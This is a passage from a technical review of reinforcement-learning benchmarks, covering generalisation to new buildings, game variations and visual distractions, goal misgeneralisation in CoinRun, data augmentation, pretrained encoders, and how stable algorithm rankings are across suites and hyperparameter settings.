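Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, applied the same approach to heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Their suite has 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 each of six types: houses, restaurants, warehouses, shops, and small and medium offices. The buildings vary in size, insulation and other properties. They also vary in climate, except for the houses, which are all in Québec. The suite reserves a tenth of the buildings for testing, with each location represented in proportion. The test therefore measures whether an agent can control a new building in a familiar climate.

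The agent adjusts settings such as airflow and the temperature of the supplied air every five minutes. It loses reward for the squared difference between the actual and target temperatures and, in some tasks, for energy use. The score is the agent's return divided by that of a reactive controller, a set of feedback rules similar to those in many real buildings. Both returns are negative, so a score below 1 means the agent did better than the controller.

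In the main test, Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of PPO agent on 100 test houses during winter. Each specialist trained in the house where it was tested, while a general agent trained in a different house each episode. A third agent trained the same way as the general one but also received facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. The specialists clearly performed best, and the agent with the extra facts beat the general one. All three usually kept the temperature near the target, but the two agents that trained in many houses failed badly in a few of the test houses, which would matter more to an owner than the median score.

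Part of the shortfall may come from missing information. The general agent had no memory, and two houses with the same temperature and weather can need different amounts of heat if one is poorly insulated. The agent may also have trained on too few houses. Each episode lasted 25,920 steps, so 4 million training steps covered at most about 160 houses, whereas some Procgen games needed thousands of levels.

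In a second experiment, a single policy learned to control shops, restaurants and both types of office. These buildings have different numbers of sensors and controls, so the policy treats each one as a collection of any number of rooms and pieces of equipment. It beat the reactive controller in some, but not all, of 20 unseen buildings. That controller was a strong baseline because its settings had been tuned on test buildings. Even PPO agents trained for a single building don't always beat it. In eight houses with a constant target temperature and no energy penalty, such agents had a median score of 0.09 in one season and 3.23 in the other.

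### The coin at the end of the level

All of these tests draw training and test cases from the same generator, so anything that is fixed in training is also fixed in the test. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to run to the right will both collect it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent learns to collect the coin or to reach the end of the level. They trained PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. That is far more levels than agents need to close the usual gap between training and test performance. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the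 agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. In one example, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

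A test on new levels can't detect this problem, however many levels it includes. Write G(π, ℓ) for the return of policy π on level ℓ, and p for the generator's full distribution. Suppose that one policy seeks the coin, another seeks the right-hand end, and both are equally good at avoiding obstacles. They earn the same return on every level that the generator can produce, so their averages are also the same:

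E[G(π_coin, ℓ)] = E[G(π_right, ℓ)], with ℓ drawn from p

Both policies could get a perfect test score and have a gap of zero. Only a level that the generator never produces, such as one with the coin in the middle, can distinguish them.

Success on new levels shows that an agent hasn't just memorised its training levels and can handle new combinations of whatever the generator varies. It doesn't show which feature the agent relies on when several always occur together, or what the agent will do when something that was constant in every level changes.

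In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so it would be hard to call either choice a mistake without knowing what the designer wanted.

An agent that has not learned the intended goal may not have learned the obvious alternative either. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable to test whether the agent had learned to reach the wall or just to move right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The network had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, moving right when choosing actions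 and being near the wall when predicting reward.

Agents generalize better when the goal's position varies during training. When only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent trained with cheese near the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

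Armstrong and colleagues tried another remedy. Their agent explored levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving reward, and used what it saw to form two guesses about its goal. After a person picked the right one, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and the agent practised in the new setting, so the result isn't directly comparable with the original test. Both remedies also require someone to suspect that the coin's position might matter, or at least require access to levels where it changes.

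### Changed rules in Atari

Atari games have no level generator, but researchers can change them by editing the console's memory while a game runs. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a set of such changes and found that PPO agents' scores fell in slightly altered games. By 2025 the set had more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

A lower score in an altered game might only mean that the game has become harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that should make games easier or about as hard as before. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the paddle. One variation freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards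 the agent. This should make the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but agents that rely on the paddle do worse.

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent, without further training, on about 30 variations of 17 games. All the agents scored significantly lower overall than in the original games. IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once, did best among the agents that learn from pixels. Its average stayed above the human reference, but its score fell by more than half in ten of the 15 games in a set with one variation per game.

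They also recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two more. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars but also made robberies more valuable, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. Even there, people's scores fell much less than the agents' did.

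The comparison favors people. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did worse on them, so the results don't show how often agents fail on simplified games in general. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' policies were frozen, and people already knew what cars are. Still, most people would expect an agent that has mastered Freeway to cross a road where the cars are stopped or absent, and its score on the normal game doesn't show whether it can.

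The reason for a failure is often less clear than in Pong. If an agent fails the first time it encounters stationary cars, it might have learned a misleading shortcut, or its network might respond erratically to unfamiliar situations. Langosco and colleagues would call the second a failure of capability rather than a wrong goal. A lower score alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. The best of them, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games.

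## Testing under changes of appearance

Agents that learn from pixels, unlike those that receive a list of objects, have to work out which parts of an image matter. An agent trained against a single background can easily learn to depend on it. Several suites test for this by changing how the same world is drawn.

A purely visual shift changes only how the environment renders its states. In the notation for partially observable environments, the function φ that maps a state to an image changes, while the transition probabilities T and the reward R stay the same. For example, switching a simulated road from day to night changes the image but not the sharpness of the bends or the quality of the brakes. A driving agent that received the exact position of every car instead of an image would do as well at night as in daylight.

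### Suites that change several things at once

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) modifies six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. The original suite draws each task against one static background. The modified version adds videos behind the robot, random colours for every object and a moving camera, each with adjustable strength, and keeps the physics the same.

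Agents trained on the plain tasks coped best with new colours and worst with new backgrounds. Blending a new background into the usual one at a strength of less than 10% was enough to halve the best methods' scores. Distractions also lowered scores more in combination than their separate effects would predict. In one test, with the distractions also present during training, the QT-Opt algorithm kept 52% of its normal score when only the camera moved, 91% when only the colours changed and 83% when only the backgrounds changed. If these effects were independent, it would keep 0.52 × 0.91 × 0.83, or 39%, with all three. It kept 13%, barely more than agents whose camera pointed away from the task.

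*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which uses five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and trains every agent in one fixed, plain environment. Its four test sets have mild colour changes, strong colour changes, a video in place of the sky, and a video in place of the whole background. One agent scored 606 on the walking task when a video replaced the sky and 56 when a video replaced the whole background. The colour sets recolour the background, the floor and the robot together, so a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

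*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks, with walking robots, a robot arm, a dexterous hand, driving and indoor navigation. It varies appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body. The last two aren't purely visual changes, because a car trained on highways needs to steer differently at a roundabout, and a different arm moves differently. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and no algorithm they tested handled either change well. Their new road layouts also came with heavy rain at sunset, so either the road or the weather could have caused a failure there.

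Researchers still use these designs. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests agents on the Distracting Control Suite with background videos held out from training, and *VIGOR* (2026) uses seven kinds of distraction at two strengths each. The method in *TaskSense* (2026) matches DreamerV3 on the plain control tasks but does much better when the background moves, which tests on the plain suite alone would not have shown.

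### One change at a time

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a suite in which each test changes a single visual setting. The agent plays a two-dimensional platform game, seeing one 128-by-128-pixel image at a time, and can move left, move right and jump, in any combination. It earns reward for reaching new ground to the right and loses some for jumping, for standing still and for every step. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the agent travels at least 490 units, close to the most it can cover in that time.

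The suite has 34 pairs, each with a training version and a changed version of the game. The pairs fall into six groups, or axes: the character's appearance, the background, distractors, lighting effects, image filters and the colour of the platforms. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO with a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on ten seeds for 25 million steps. The game alone can run at 33 million steps per second on one GPU, but training runs at about 52,000 steps per second. The full set of runs took about 500 GPU-hours.

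### The induced state policy

Write π(a | o) for the agent's policy given an image o, and O_ξ(o | s) for the probability that the visual setting ξ produces image o when the game is in state s. Averaging the policy over the images that a state can produce gives the induced state policy:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s)

This is how likely the agent is to take each action in a given game state, averaged over the possible images of that state.

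Take a game with two states, flat ground and a pit ahead, in which the agent should walk on flat ground and jump at a pit. At each step the game draws either a clear or a cloudy sky, with equal probability. After training, the agent jumps at the pit in all clear images and 80% of cloudy ones. On flat ground it jumps in none of the clear images and 20% of the cloudy ones. A designer then adds a dark filter, and the agent's responses change:

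| State | Chance of jumping, normal images | Chance of jumping, dark filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1 | (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1 |
| Pit ahead | (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9 | (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2 |

Suppose the agent has to walk over one piece of flat ground and then jump one pit. It succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with normal images and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with the filter. An agent that receives the state directly instead of images, and jumps with the probabilities in the table, also succeeds 81% of the time with the first column and 18% with the second. The pit's width and the effect of a jump stay the same, so the whole gap comes from the change in the jumping probabilities. The filter could have changed those only through what the agent sees.

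Cherepanov and colleagues prove the general version. A pixel policy under setting ξ has the same expected return as its induced state policy in the underlying game, and the same holds for distance, success and any other measure of what happened. The proof assumes that the agent has no memory and that each image depends only on the current state. If the game keeps one background for the whole episode, the averaging has to be done separately for each background. The theorem doesn't explain why a network responds badly to particular images.

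### What the agents lost

| What changed | Pairs | Success, training version | Success, changed version | Fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Platform colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

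Some changes did no harm. For example, adding other characters, drawn from 27 designs, left success at 0.80. But adding seven moving shapes that looked just like the agent's own character cut success from 0.75 to 0.06.

With image filters applied, the agents' success rate collapsed, although they travelled only 11.7% less far. They could still move right but rarely finished. This is partly because success is defined strictly, as a nearly flawless run with only about ten steps to spare. In one pair, indigo circles in the background reduced the average distance from 498.5 to 479.2, while success fell from 0.99 to 0.57. Success is therefore best read alongside distance and return.

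The scores are also maxima. Cherepanov and colleagues tested each run periodically during training, took the best value of each measure and averaged these values over seeds. They wanted to know what a method could achieve at its best, without choosing an arbitrary stopping point. But an engineer can't pick the best moment for conditions the agent hasn't encountered yet. Their settings gave only about five tests per run, so the inflation may be modest, but it probably makes the agents look more robust than they were. The best distance and the best success rate may also come from different moments in training.

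The choice of pairs matters more, because a different mix would give different averages. Cherepanov and colleagues picked the pairs after a pilot sweep with the same kind of PPO agent, deliberately keeping a mix of severe and mild failures. The figure for platform colour comes from a single pair. They warn against treating the order of the axes as a general ranking of difficulty. Training was noisy too. All nine filter pairs started from a game without filters, yet average success in training ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across the nine groups of ten runs.

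A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump succeeds in 59% of episodes, so the trained agents' 56% success rate with distractors is weak evidence that they were still using the image. Procgen avoids this problem by setting zero at the score of an agent that cannot see the screen. Return distinguishes the trained agents from the fixed policy here, because jumping reduces it. The fixed policy's return was about −5,000, while the trained agents averaged −652 even under filters. The trained agents may have succeeded so much less often than the fixed policy under filters because an agent that jumps sparingly has to see the obstacles.

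### More varied backgrounds in training

The background pairs include a useful comparison, because some of the agents trained with several backgrounds:

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Black | Any of 128 pictures | 0.90 | 0.06 |
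| One picture | Another picture | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Training on three plain background colours prevented most of the failure on three new ones, much as a few randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun. Training on even one picture worked far better than training on a black background. This may be because a picture contains many colours and textures, whereas an agent trained against black can treat anything coloured as part of the game, but Cherepanov and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The tests in the last two rows used only one new picture each, so they don't show how the agents would perform on all 128.

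More varied training seems to help only up to a point in harder tasks. When Stone and colleagues added more background videos to training, scores on unseen videos rose and then levelled off, while scores on the training videos fell.

### Data augmentation

A designer who can't build more backgrounds can use data augmentation, for example by blending photographs into the training images. The changes shouldn't affect which action is right, so the agent sees many versions of the same state and is less likely to rely on the background.

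Hansen and Wang distinguish weak augmentations from strong ones. Weak augmentations speed up learning but do little to help an agent handle new appearances. One example is random cropping, which shifts the image by a few pixels. Stone and colleagues report that on the plain control tasks, the SAC algorithm averaged 265 without random cropping and 836 with it. Strong augmentations help with new appearances but can slow learning, and can destabilise it because the agent's estimates of future reward vary between versions of the same image.

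Hansen and Wang's remedy, SODA, keeps the altered images away from the policy's own training. The policy learns from ordinary images. A separate objective trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, to produce similar features for an altered image and its original. They tested it on a simulated arm that pushes a cube to a target. These are the average returns, where an agent gains a point for each step with the cube in place:

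| Augmentation beyond cropping | Training environment | New colours | Video background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Random filter, in policy training | 0.2 | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| Random filter, with SODA | 14.4 | 1.4 | −4.5 |
| Blended photograph, in policy training | 15.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Blended photograph, with SODA | 21.3 | 18.0 | 13.9 |

SODA stopped the random filter from ruining training, but the agent trained with both still did worse in new conditions than one with no extra augmentation. Blended photographs worked well even for new colours, which look nothing like photographs. Hansen and Wang suggest that the photographs vary more aspects of the image, including texture and local colour. The tests also changed the camera and lighting, so they measure robustness to a mixture of changes.

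The augmentation that worked in KAGE-Bench covered a random patch of the image with a block of colour. It raised training success to 1.00 on all eight of the hardest pairs and reduced the loss of success on seven. The gains were often small. Success rose from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, but only from 0.01 to 0.03 with all hues reversed. On the remaining pair, where the platforms changed from cyan to red, success fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

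PPO with randomly cropped and resized images succeeded in about 1% of episodes, even in the training version of the game. Cherepanov and colleagues think this is because a platform game depends on exact positions. A crop can remove the character from the image, and resizing changes the apparent distance to a pit, which the agent needs to time a jump.

This explanation is plausible for PPO, since the same algorithm learned well with coloured patches. It is less certain for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which also failed, because they use different learning algorithms and Cherepanov and colleagues don't report running them without the spatial changes. A small shift also moves the character and the pit together, so the distance between them stays the same. The safest conclusion is that an augmentation has to preserve whatever the task depends on, which varies between suites.

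### Encoders trained on other images

Another option is to start with an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images. The evidence on whether this makes agents more robust is mixed, partly because experiments have tested very different changes. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that when agents learned a model of their environment, pretrained encoders neither sped up learning nor helped in new conditions.

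In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) suspected that those tests had been too mild, because training had included the same kinds of change. They replaced DreamerV3's encoder with DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million images, or CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. When a robot arm had to pick up new objects from new positions, the pretrained encoders again did no better than an encoder trained from scratch.

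The results reversed when something that had been constant in training changed. On a darker wooden table, the agent with the standard encoder tended to turn its camera away from the table and did worse than random play. The agent with DINOv2 partly retrained for the task lost 28% of its performance. In a driving simulator, the standard agent's performance fell by 79% in cloud, fog and rain, and by 87% in darker, harsher weather. The agent with DINOv2 left unchanged lost 6% and 33%.

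Retraining the whole encoder removed much of the protection that pretraining gave against changes in appearance. Fully retrained agents coped with the milder weather, but their performance dropped sharply in the harsher weather. Their encoders had also become very poor at classifying ordinary photographs, which suggests they had lost many of the general features that made them useful. Jones and colleagues used only three seeds and two environments. The pretrained encoders were also larger and received sharper images than the standard one, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

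Pretrained encoders do not always cope well with changes of appearance. In *RL-ViGen*, a method with an encoder pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection did best at indoor navigation but struggled with driving in the dark. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained encoders could fail after even minor changes to a scene. Their robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to test an encoder on the changes that matter for its intended use.

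Faster learning is a separate benefit, and pretrained encoders don't reliably provide it. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong et al., 2026) compared encoders on simulated robot arms without introducing new appearances at test time. With the EXPO algorithm, DINOv2 did no better on average than an encoder that started from random weights. With PPO, DINOv2 raised average success on three tasks from 86.4% to 90.6%. Another encoder reached 96.8% after being trained on demonstrations of the same task to predict how much reward each action would lead to, but it must be retrained for every new task.

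## Whether rankings of algorithms hold on other suites

Engineers usually consult benchmark tables to choose an algorithm for a new problem. A table helps with this only if its ranking holds on that problem. The simplest test is to train the same algorithms on two suites that contain the same robot and compare the rankings.

### One robot in two suites

Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, has to hop forward without falling over. OpenAI Gym has one version and the DeepMind Control Suite has another, and both run on the same physics engine, MuJoCo. Voelcker and colleagues describe three important differences:

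| | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Four parts and three motorised joints | One more part and one more joint |
| Reward at each step | A bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small charge for effort | Always between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode runs on to 1,000 steps |

The difference in the last row changes what the agent experiences. Suppose an untrained robot falls after 50 steps. In Gym, it earns a bonus for each step it stayed up, then immediately starts again on its foot. In the DeepMind version, it may lie on the floor for the other 950 steps and earn nothing, so most of its early experience contains no reward to learn from.

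Voelcker and colleagues tested three algorithms that learn from reward, each with 30 seeds and the same settings in both suites. SAC trains only on steps taken in the environment. MBPO is SAC with a learned model of the environment, which generates synthetic steps as extra training data. ALM also uses synthetic experience but builds on a different base algorithm. In Gym, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. In the DeepMind version, SAC did poorly, but MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Whether synthetic experience appeared to help or ruin learning therefore depended on which suite was used.

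To check whether the rule about falling was responsible, Voelcker and colleagues built a third version, Gym without early termination. MBPO did badly there too, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before. So the rule may explain part of MBPO's failure, but it can't explain ALM's. Moderate retuning didn't help either algorithm. TD-MPC2 also uses a learned model and performs well in the DeepMind version, so a learned model isn't always a handicap there.

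The fourth algorithm, DIAYN, ignores the environment's reward and learns skills that a second network can tell apart. It learned a variety of movements in the original Gym experiments, but in the DeepMind version the robot went straight into a different fixed pose for each skill and stayed there. If falling over doesn't end the episode, holding a distinctive pose is an easy way to make a skill recognisable. This was a comparison by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the reward scores, but it suggests that the skills depended on Gym's termination rule as well as on the algorithm.

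This is only one robot, and its two versions have different numbers of joints. Voelcker and colleagues accept that some difference is unsurprising, but they object to researchers treating either version as a test of whether an algorithm can control a legged robot when the two versions lead to different conclusions.

### Why the order changed

The same reversal occurs well beyond Hopper. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared SAC and MBPO on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six seeds each. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks. With the same settings, it never did better than a random policy on six of the DeepMind tasks. ALM showed the same pattern when compared with a version of itself that used no synthetic experience.

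MBPO had about 1,000 citations by then, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil knew of only two studies that had tested it on the DeepMind suite. Long computing times were probably one reason there were so few. They estimate that producing one of their figures with the original code would have taken more than 100 GPU-days, so they wrote a faster version that needed about four. They tried several known remedies, but none worked consistently, and they concluded that the gap was fundamental.

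A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced most of the failure to two details of how MBPO trains its model. The model predicts the next state and the reward together, and training reduces their combined error. As a simplified example, suppose the model misjudges a joint's speed by 3 and predicts a reward of 0 when the true reward is 0.5. The squared errors are 9 and 0.25, so training mostly improves the speed prediction and neglects the reward.

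On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the predicted rewards clustered near zero. Synthetic steps made up 95% of each training batch. If real steps earned 0.5 on average and synthetic ones were predicted to earn nothing, the average reward in the batch would be 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, and the agent would learn to expect almost no reward from anything it did.

The second detail is that the model predicts the change in state instead of the next state. This often works well when states change slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the predictions much more uncertain.

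The repair puts the predicted quantities on a common scale and has the model predict the next state directly. Returns stayed low with either change alone. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven DeepMind tasks that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil now counted as failures, and it performed as well as before in Gym. The two exceptions were Hopper tasks. Removing a foot-contact sensor, whose readings jump suddenly, let the repaired algorithm match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

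MBPO did outperform other algorithms in Gym, but its lead depended on Gym not exposing a weakness in it. Later algorithms inherited this weakness. Two of them, which filter or penalise unreliable synthetic data, also failed on the humanoid task until they were given the same fix.

In other cases, the top algorithm changes between suites for reasons that are less well understood. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite a 2025 comparison in which the algorithm MR.Q was the strongest overall on continuous control but did worse than an older one, TD7, in Gym. DreamerV3 outperformed MR.Q on Atari, but only with a model forty times as large.

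### Kendall's tau

When two algorithms swap places, it is easy to describe. Comparing longer lists requires a measure of agreement, and a common choice is Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of algorithms and checks whether both lists put them in the same order. With no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose one suite ranks three algorithms, A, B, and C. There are three pairs to check: A and B, A and C, and B and C.

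| Order on the second suite | Same order | Reversed | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. A tau of 0 means half the pairs agree, as expected from shuffling the list at random. Tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, so someone who only wants the best algorithm should also check whether the winner changed.

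### Ten algorithms on 114 datasets

In a much larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. These algorithms learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and don't act in the environment until they are tested. Some imitate the recorded behaviour, while others also use the rewards to look for better behaviour.

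Half the datasets involve continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and nearly all the rest come from Atari games. Omi and colleagues planned about 200 training runs with different settings for each algorithm on each dataset. They scaled scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches the average return of the recorded episodes.

On the 57 continuous-control datasets, the overall winner was ACT, which imitates recorded behaviour a short sequence of actions at a time. Omi and colleagues then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes to see how often a smaller benchmark would have named another winner:

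| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.70% |
| 12 | 23.80% |
| 15 | 20.80% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

Twelve datasets is a realistic number, since the original paper on Decision Transformer (DT), one of the ten algorithms, used that many for continuous control. With 25 datasets, the rate fell to about 10%. Omi and colleagues also found subsets of 10 to 12 datasets in which ACT, DT or another algorithm, BCQ, won by a clear margin. A researcher who chose the datasets after seeing the results could therefore have made any of the three look best.

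If anything, these rates understate the problem for someone moving to a new suite. They include only subsets in which the same rival came first by both interquartile mean and optimality gap. Each subset of 20 also contains more than a third of the 57 datasets in the suite it is compared with, whereas a new suite would share none with the old one. However, the strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores, so choosing the wrong one may reduce performance only slightly.

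Omi and colleagues also grouped the 57 datasets by who or what had produced the recordings:

| Source of the recordings | Datasets | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Scripted controllers | 8 | BCQ |
| People | 7 | ACT |
| A planner and a trained agent together | 6 | ACT |
| Policies that imitate other recordings | 4 | DT |

When algorithms were ranked by interquartile mean, the average tau between the rankings from two sources was 0.173, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. Omi and colleagues conclude that rankings transfer unusually poorly between sources.

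The difference looks smaller when counted in pairs of algorithms. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs. A tau of 0.173 means that two rankings order about 26 of them the same way, and 0.26 means about 28, so the source of the data seems to account for only about two pairs. Even random groups disagreed on about 17 pairs. Four of the five groups have eight datasets or fewer, which may be too few to produce a stable ranking.

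Changing the type of task can have a larger effect. CQL, which deliberately keeps its estimates of future reward low, came last of the ten algorithms on continuous control. On Atari, where only five of the algorithms ran, it came third, behind two forms of plain imitation and ahead of DT and BCQ. Omi and colleagues also ran the original CQL code and got similar results on continuous control, so a simple programming mistake is unlikely to explain its last place there.

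It isn't clear how far these results apply to agents that learn by acting. Offline algorithms can't explore, and their rankings depend partly on who made the recordings, which isn't a factor in ordinary online training. The exact percentages probably won't carry over, but the lesson about small benchmarks is more likely to, because it depends mainly on algorithms having different strengths on different tasks.

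### Settings can matter more than seeds

An algorithm's rank also depends on its hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of each update. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The figure fell to 83% after they removed outlying settings.

This result depends on the range of settings searched, because including bad settings produces bad scores. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting and the choice of seed mattered about equally. Poor tuning is therefore the greater danger when researchers run competing algorithms with the default settings. On 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ after both were tuned, much as changing one setting reordered the safe methods in *CRAX*. In continuous control, 25 to 50 tuning trials produced most of the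 improvement in scores, but the ranking took more trials to stabilize.

A researcher who tunes each algorithm separately in every environment, using few runs, may pick a setting that did well only by luck. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this produces a wrong ranking. They ran four algorithms 250 times with every setting in six small environments, then drew smaller samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With three runs per setting, 54% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly on Cliff World, 47% on Acrobot and 7% on Cartpole. Even with 30 runs, 22% were wrong on Acrobot.

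Their alternative is to choose one setting for all the environments. A researcher first runs every setting a few times in each environment, then converts each score to the percentage of all recorded runs in that environment that it beats, so that scores can be averaged across environments. The setting with the highest average then gets many more runs to measure its performance accurately. With three runs for choosing the setting and 250 for the final measurement, the four algorithms came out in the correct overall order in all 10,000 simulated papers. The order within single environments was less reliable.

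DeepQ, a variant of DQN, looked dependable when tuned separately for each environment, but with one setting for all six, it did worse than random play in Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Perfect agreement here means that repeated experiments on the same six environments reach the same conclusion. It doesn't show that the algorithms would rank in the same order in a seventh environment. Patterson and colleagues came closer to testing this when they chose settings using two randomly selected environments and then measured performance in all six. The ranking varied widely from one simulated paper to the next, even with 100 runs for each setting.

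Settings seem to carry over better when they come from many environments. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of runs from each training environment, pooled them, and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. For six algorithms in 25 environments not used to choose the settings, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.47, with a software library's defaults, to 0.70. Full tuning in each environment reached 0.93, so the pooled settings achieved about half of the possible gain. They work as a starting point, but a comparison without further tuning could still favour whichever algorithm needs the least tuning.

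### Predicting scores within a suite

Within one suite, an algorithm's scores on a few environments can closely predict its overall result. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched for the five games that best predicted an algorithm's median score over the usual set of 57. They were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. A weighted sum of their scores, on a logarithmic scale, explains 98.4% of the variation in the median and is typically within about 10% of the true value.

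The choice of games matters more than their number. The seven games in the first DQN paper explain 75.6% of the variation, less than Name This Game does by itself (86.4%). Pong is a poor predictor because most algorithms reach its maximum score. Games where rewards are very hard to find are also poor predictors, because many algorithms do no better on them than random play.

Atari-5 works because scores on many Atari games rise and fall together. The most closely correlated pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have nearly the same rules. There are exceptions. For example, algorithms that do well on Skiing tend to do worse on Alien. Atari-5 also predicts scores on the hard exploration games badly, and Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing those separately. No subset can show an improvement that occurs only in a game it leaves out.

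A 10% error in a score is small, but it can reverse the ranking of two algorithms with similar scores. Over all 57 games, the algorithm IQN has a median of 237 and Rainbow has 227. Atari-5 estimates these medians as 215 and 225, which reverses their order. Aitchison and colleagues also tested their method on four algorithms compared in a later paper. It reversed one of the six pairs, so tau was (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Five games are enough to separate Rainbow from Agent57, whose median is nearly nine times as high, but not to reliably rank algorithms with similar scores.

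The weights are also specific to Atari. Aitchison and colleagues suggest applying the method to Procgen or simulated robots, which would require finding new environments and weights for each suite. A good Atari-5 score predicts a good score on the full Atari suite, but claims about robots need separate evidence.

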